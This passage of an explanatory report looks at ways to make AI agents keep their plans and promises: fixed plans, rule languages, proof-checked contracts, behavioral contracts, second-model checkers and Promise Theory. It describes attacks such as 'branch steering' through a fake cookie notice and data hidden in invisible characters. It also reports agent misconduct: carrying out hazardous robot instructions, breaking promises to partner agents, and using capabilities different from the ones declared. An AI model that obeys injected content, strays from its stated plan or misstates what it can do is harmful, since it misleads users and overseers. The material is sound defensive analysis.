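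They report that this keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure seems to come from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed when it was free to look at the screen and react. With a fixed plan, it completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. Most users would care about the lower figure, because they can't easily tell which of five attempts was right, and a failed attempt may already have changed something.

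An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. In one test, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. They use the term "branch steering" for tricking an agent into following a legitimate branch for a false reason. The hijacked drone that reports a strong wind to excuse a change of route poses a similar problem. Checking the screen against the page's underlying code caught only some of the disguised advertisements, and adding a check by a second model didn't reliably help.

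### Limits that leave the route open

Many commitments only need to rule out certain actions, as the drone's promise to stay away from pylon 30 did. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such limits. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to check and a response.

Suppose a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. The payment is routine if Bob is her son, but she may also have a new colleague called Bob. A rule can make the software check every transfer beforehand and ask her to confirm any to someone outside her family. Other rules might stop the agent, trigger a preset action or make the model reconsider.

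Wang and colleagues tried this with an agent that controls a household robot. Without rules, the agent carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, including 79% of the instructions that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Completion fell much further for most CaMeL agents, though they were tested on different tasks.

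The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the benchmark, so the results show that such rules can stop known dangers, but not that people will think of the right rules beforehand. OpenAI's o1, a model since superseded, wrote rules for the household robot from a few examples. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards.

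Rules can also require an action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a 2026 system that can require an agent to send a confirmation after every refund. If the agent tries to do something else first, the monitor rejects that action. If a confirmation is still missing at the end of the session, the system reminds the agent, then records a failure if the agent doesn't send it. The software therefore detects when a promised message hasn't been sent, a lapse that causes trouble in human teams when it goes unnoticed.

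#### Proving that each action is allowed

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) go further and require a mathematical proof before every action. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit no more than 2,000 euros, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate.

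To book a hotel for 900 euros, the agent has to submit a proof that all three limits will still hold, however the hotel's system responds. A separate program checks the proof and then makes the booking. The agent now has 1,100 euros left, so it can't produce a valid proof for a booking of 1,200 euros. It also can't produce a valid proof for sending the passport to an address in a fraudulent email, because the address isn't the consulate's, so the checker doesn't have to recognise the fraud.

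If the agent commits only to a budget, it can choose the hotels as it goes along, which avoids the main drawback of early planning. But the family then knows in advance only that the agent won't overspend, not where they will sleep. If they need to tell relatives where to find them, an itinerary would be more useful than a budget.

The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, but only if the contract matches what the family meant and the descriptions of what each tool does are accurate. The hotel ratings come from another AI model and are taken as true under the contract. Someone who manipulated that model's ratings could get a bad hotel approved without breaking the contract.

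### Agent contracts that measure conduct

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts a method from ordinary software engineering, in which programmers specify what must be true before, during and after a piece of code runs. His contracts have four parts:

- preconditions, which must hold before the agent starts;
- invariants, which must hold throughout;
- governance policies, such as limits on spending or on which tools the agent may use;
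- recovery steps for when the agent breaks a rule.

Invariants and policies can be hard or soft. Breaking a hard rule even once breaches the contract, but an agent may break a soft rule if it recovers soon enough. Language models don't always behave the same way twice, so Bhardwaj defines compliance with three numbers, p, δ and k. The agent must have a probability of at least p of keeping every hard rule for the whole session. It must also have a probability of at least p of recovering within k steps every time the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ. For example, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, an agent that falls below 90% of its soft rules has three steps to get back to that level, and it must do so every time in at least 95% of sessions.

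He also models how an agent gradually drifts away from its contract. If α is the rate at which it drifts and γ is the rate at which recovery corrects it, the average drift settles at

D* = α / γ

If an agent drifts by 0.02 per step and recovery removes 10% of its current drift per step, the drift settles at 0.2, where the two effects cancel out.

#### Did the contracts help?

In the main experiment, seven models acted as financial advisers in 420 six-turn conversations, half with a contract and half without. Another language model judged whether each answer followed the rules. The table shows the averages.

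| Measure | With a contract | Without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules kept | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Soft rules kept | 82.9% | 98.2% |
| Soft-rule violations per conversation | 6.15 | 0.10 |

Bhardwaj argues that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. This doesn't explain the table, because he later put recordings of the conversations without contracts through the same evaluation. The agents with contracts appear to have broken more soft rules, though the measurement may have been faulty. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 violations in six turns, as if a single rule had failed on almost every turn. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to think that these contracts made agents better at keeping soft rules.

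The evidence on hard rules is better but modest. Two of the seven models kept significantly more of them. Mistral Large 3 rose from 83.8% to 88.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 91.4% to 94.6%. The software in these tests recorded broken hard rules but didn't try to correct them, so the models were mostly following rules they had been told about rather than rules the software enforced.

The drift formula also needs a better test. In longer conversations, GPT-5.2's drift stayed at about 0.08 for eight turns and then rose to 0.17 by the twelfth. The test ended there, without showing that drift had settled. Bhardwaj didn't calculate drift for agents without contracts, so there is nothing to compare these figures with.

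*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a way to manage contracts over an agent's whole life, with enforcement at a control point outside the agent. That seems right, since a model that has misinterpreted a rule can't be relied on to detect its own violations.

#### Using a second model as the checker

The control point could be a language model, but it should probably be a different model from the one it checks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had pairs of agents carry out 18,000 tasks in which the first agent handed its work to the second. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed.

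If two agents each fail on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, both will fail on 1% of tasks. With 90% overlap, both will fail on about 9.5%, so the second agent adds almost no protection. Pairing two different models reduced the overlap, but choosing them from different companies made no further significant difference. The experiment tested only agents that shared a job, but an agent reviewing another's work seems likely to have a similar problem if it tends to miss the same things.

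### Can users catch a bad plan?

A plan written in advance also gives the user a chance to approve it. Approving one plan should be less tiring than approving every action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect approving every action to be a nuisance, particularly when the actions are commands that only a computer expert would understand, and they warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. This is an argument rather than a finding from user tests, but it fits the earlier evidence that people with other work to do stop checking a machine that performs steadily.

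The user also has to be able to read the plan. The operator's email took two actions, which she could check in seconds. Foerster and colleagues found that the computer-use agents' plans averaged 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and that about half of a plan's steps wouldn't run on any given attempt. Few people would read a plan that long before letting an agent do a small task such as changing a font.

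Users also could not easily learn what a normal plan looks like, so they would struggle to spot a strange one. Plans that a model wrote for the same computer task had an average similarity of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for plans in AgentDojo.

The timing of approval also affects which faults the operator can catch. If she approves the plan for John's email before the assistant reads the calendar, she can catch a wrong recipient but not a false flight time, because the assistant hasn't written the email yet. If she approves the finished email, she can catch the false time, provided she knows the right one, but she may miss stolen information that an attacker has had the model encode in invisible characters. An important message may therefore need both approvals.

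Asking only about suspicious actions reduces the number of requests, but many may still be needless. Wang and colleagues tested their rules on an agent deliberately given risky programming instructions. The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers inspected these and judged 58 (17%) to be harmless. In ordinary use, where far fewer programs are dangerous, a much larger share of the warnings would be false. Users would also have less time and expertise than the researchers to judge each warning.

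Showing the user the plan's limits might be better than showing its code. A summary could state that the agent will send one email to John, open no websites and spend no money. Ordinary software should produce this summary from the plan, because a model that wrote a bad plan might also describe it badly.

### When the agent only gives its word

Often no software enforces the plan, so the user has to decide how far to rely on what the agent has told her. Burgess (2026) applies Promise Theory to this problem in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*. The theory dates from 2004 and grew out of work on software that manages computers without central control. Its basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

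By this rule, the operator's assistant can promise to send the schedule by nine o'clock, but not that John will have read it by then. That depends on John, and also on the mail system. The theory writes a promise as an offer and an acceptance, where S is the sender, R is the receiver and b is the promised behaviour:

S → R: +b (S offers b)

R → S: −b (R accepts b)

The promise can affect R only where the offer and the acceptance overlap. If the assistant offers John a schedule every day but he agrees to read only Monday's, he can rely on it only on Mondays. Like Singh, Burgess thinks a promise can exist before anyone accepts it. But he agrees with Castelfranchi that acceptance matters, because the promise can't affect R without it.

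The rule is useful for teams of agents because it identifies promises that go beyond what an agent controls. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, an agent asked to fetch data about a particular machine or period couldn't find it and returned data about a similar machine or a nearby period instead. The coordinating agent had written its program in advance and sometimes carried on as if it had the right data. It could have promised to check that any data it received was for the right machine and dates, and to tell the user if it wasn't, but it couldn't have promised that the other agent would find the data.

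No one can guarantee that a language model will ignore a hidden instruction. The interpreter that runs the model's plan is a much simpler program, and it can be built to carry out only the actions listed. Enforcement therefore makes adherence to the plan depend on the interpreter, which is more reliable for this purpose than the model.

In Burgess's view, anyone who relies on a promise accepts the risk that it will be broken, and should have a second supplier or a backup plan. He treats blame as a separate question for social norms and the law. His advice is sensible for the operator, who can phone John if the schedule matters, but it is less fair to a crew that had no say in which assistant she uses.

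#### Checking an agent's word

Agents already choose partners based on what those partners declare. Under Agent2Agent, an open standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its skills. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) warns that an agent can declare one capability and use another without being detected anywhere in the chain of delegation. The company has built a tool that gives agents artificial tasks and examines records of what they do. Red Hat has an interest in stressing the problem, but the gap exists because the cards are meant to help agents find each other, not to control them. A test shows only how an agent behaved on that occasion, and the agent may behave differently after an update or an attack.

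A stated plan may not be a good forecast of what the model would do if it planned again. The computer-use plans had very little in common across attempts, though different plans can sometimes lead to the same result. In the programming experiments described earlier, agents sometimes broke their promises to their partners.

Users can get more useful promises from an agent by asking for ones that something outside the agent can check. The operator's assistant might promise to send one email, to John, with no attachment. The mail server can check all three points without relying on the assistant's report. The server can't check whether the email summarises the calendar accurately, so the operator would have to compare the two herself.

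How soon anyone notices that an agent has departed from its plan depends on when its actions are checked against that plan. Suppose an agent declares that it will send only one email. A mail server that checks each message against the declaration before sending it will block a second email. If someone instead reads the server's records every Friday, a second email sent on Monday may go unnoticed for four days.
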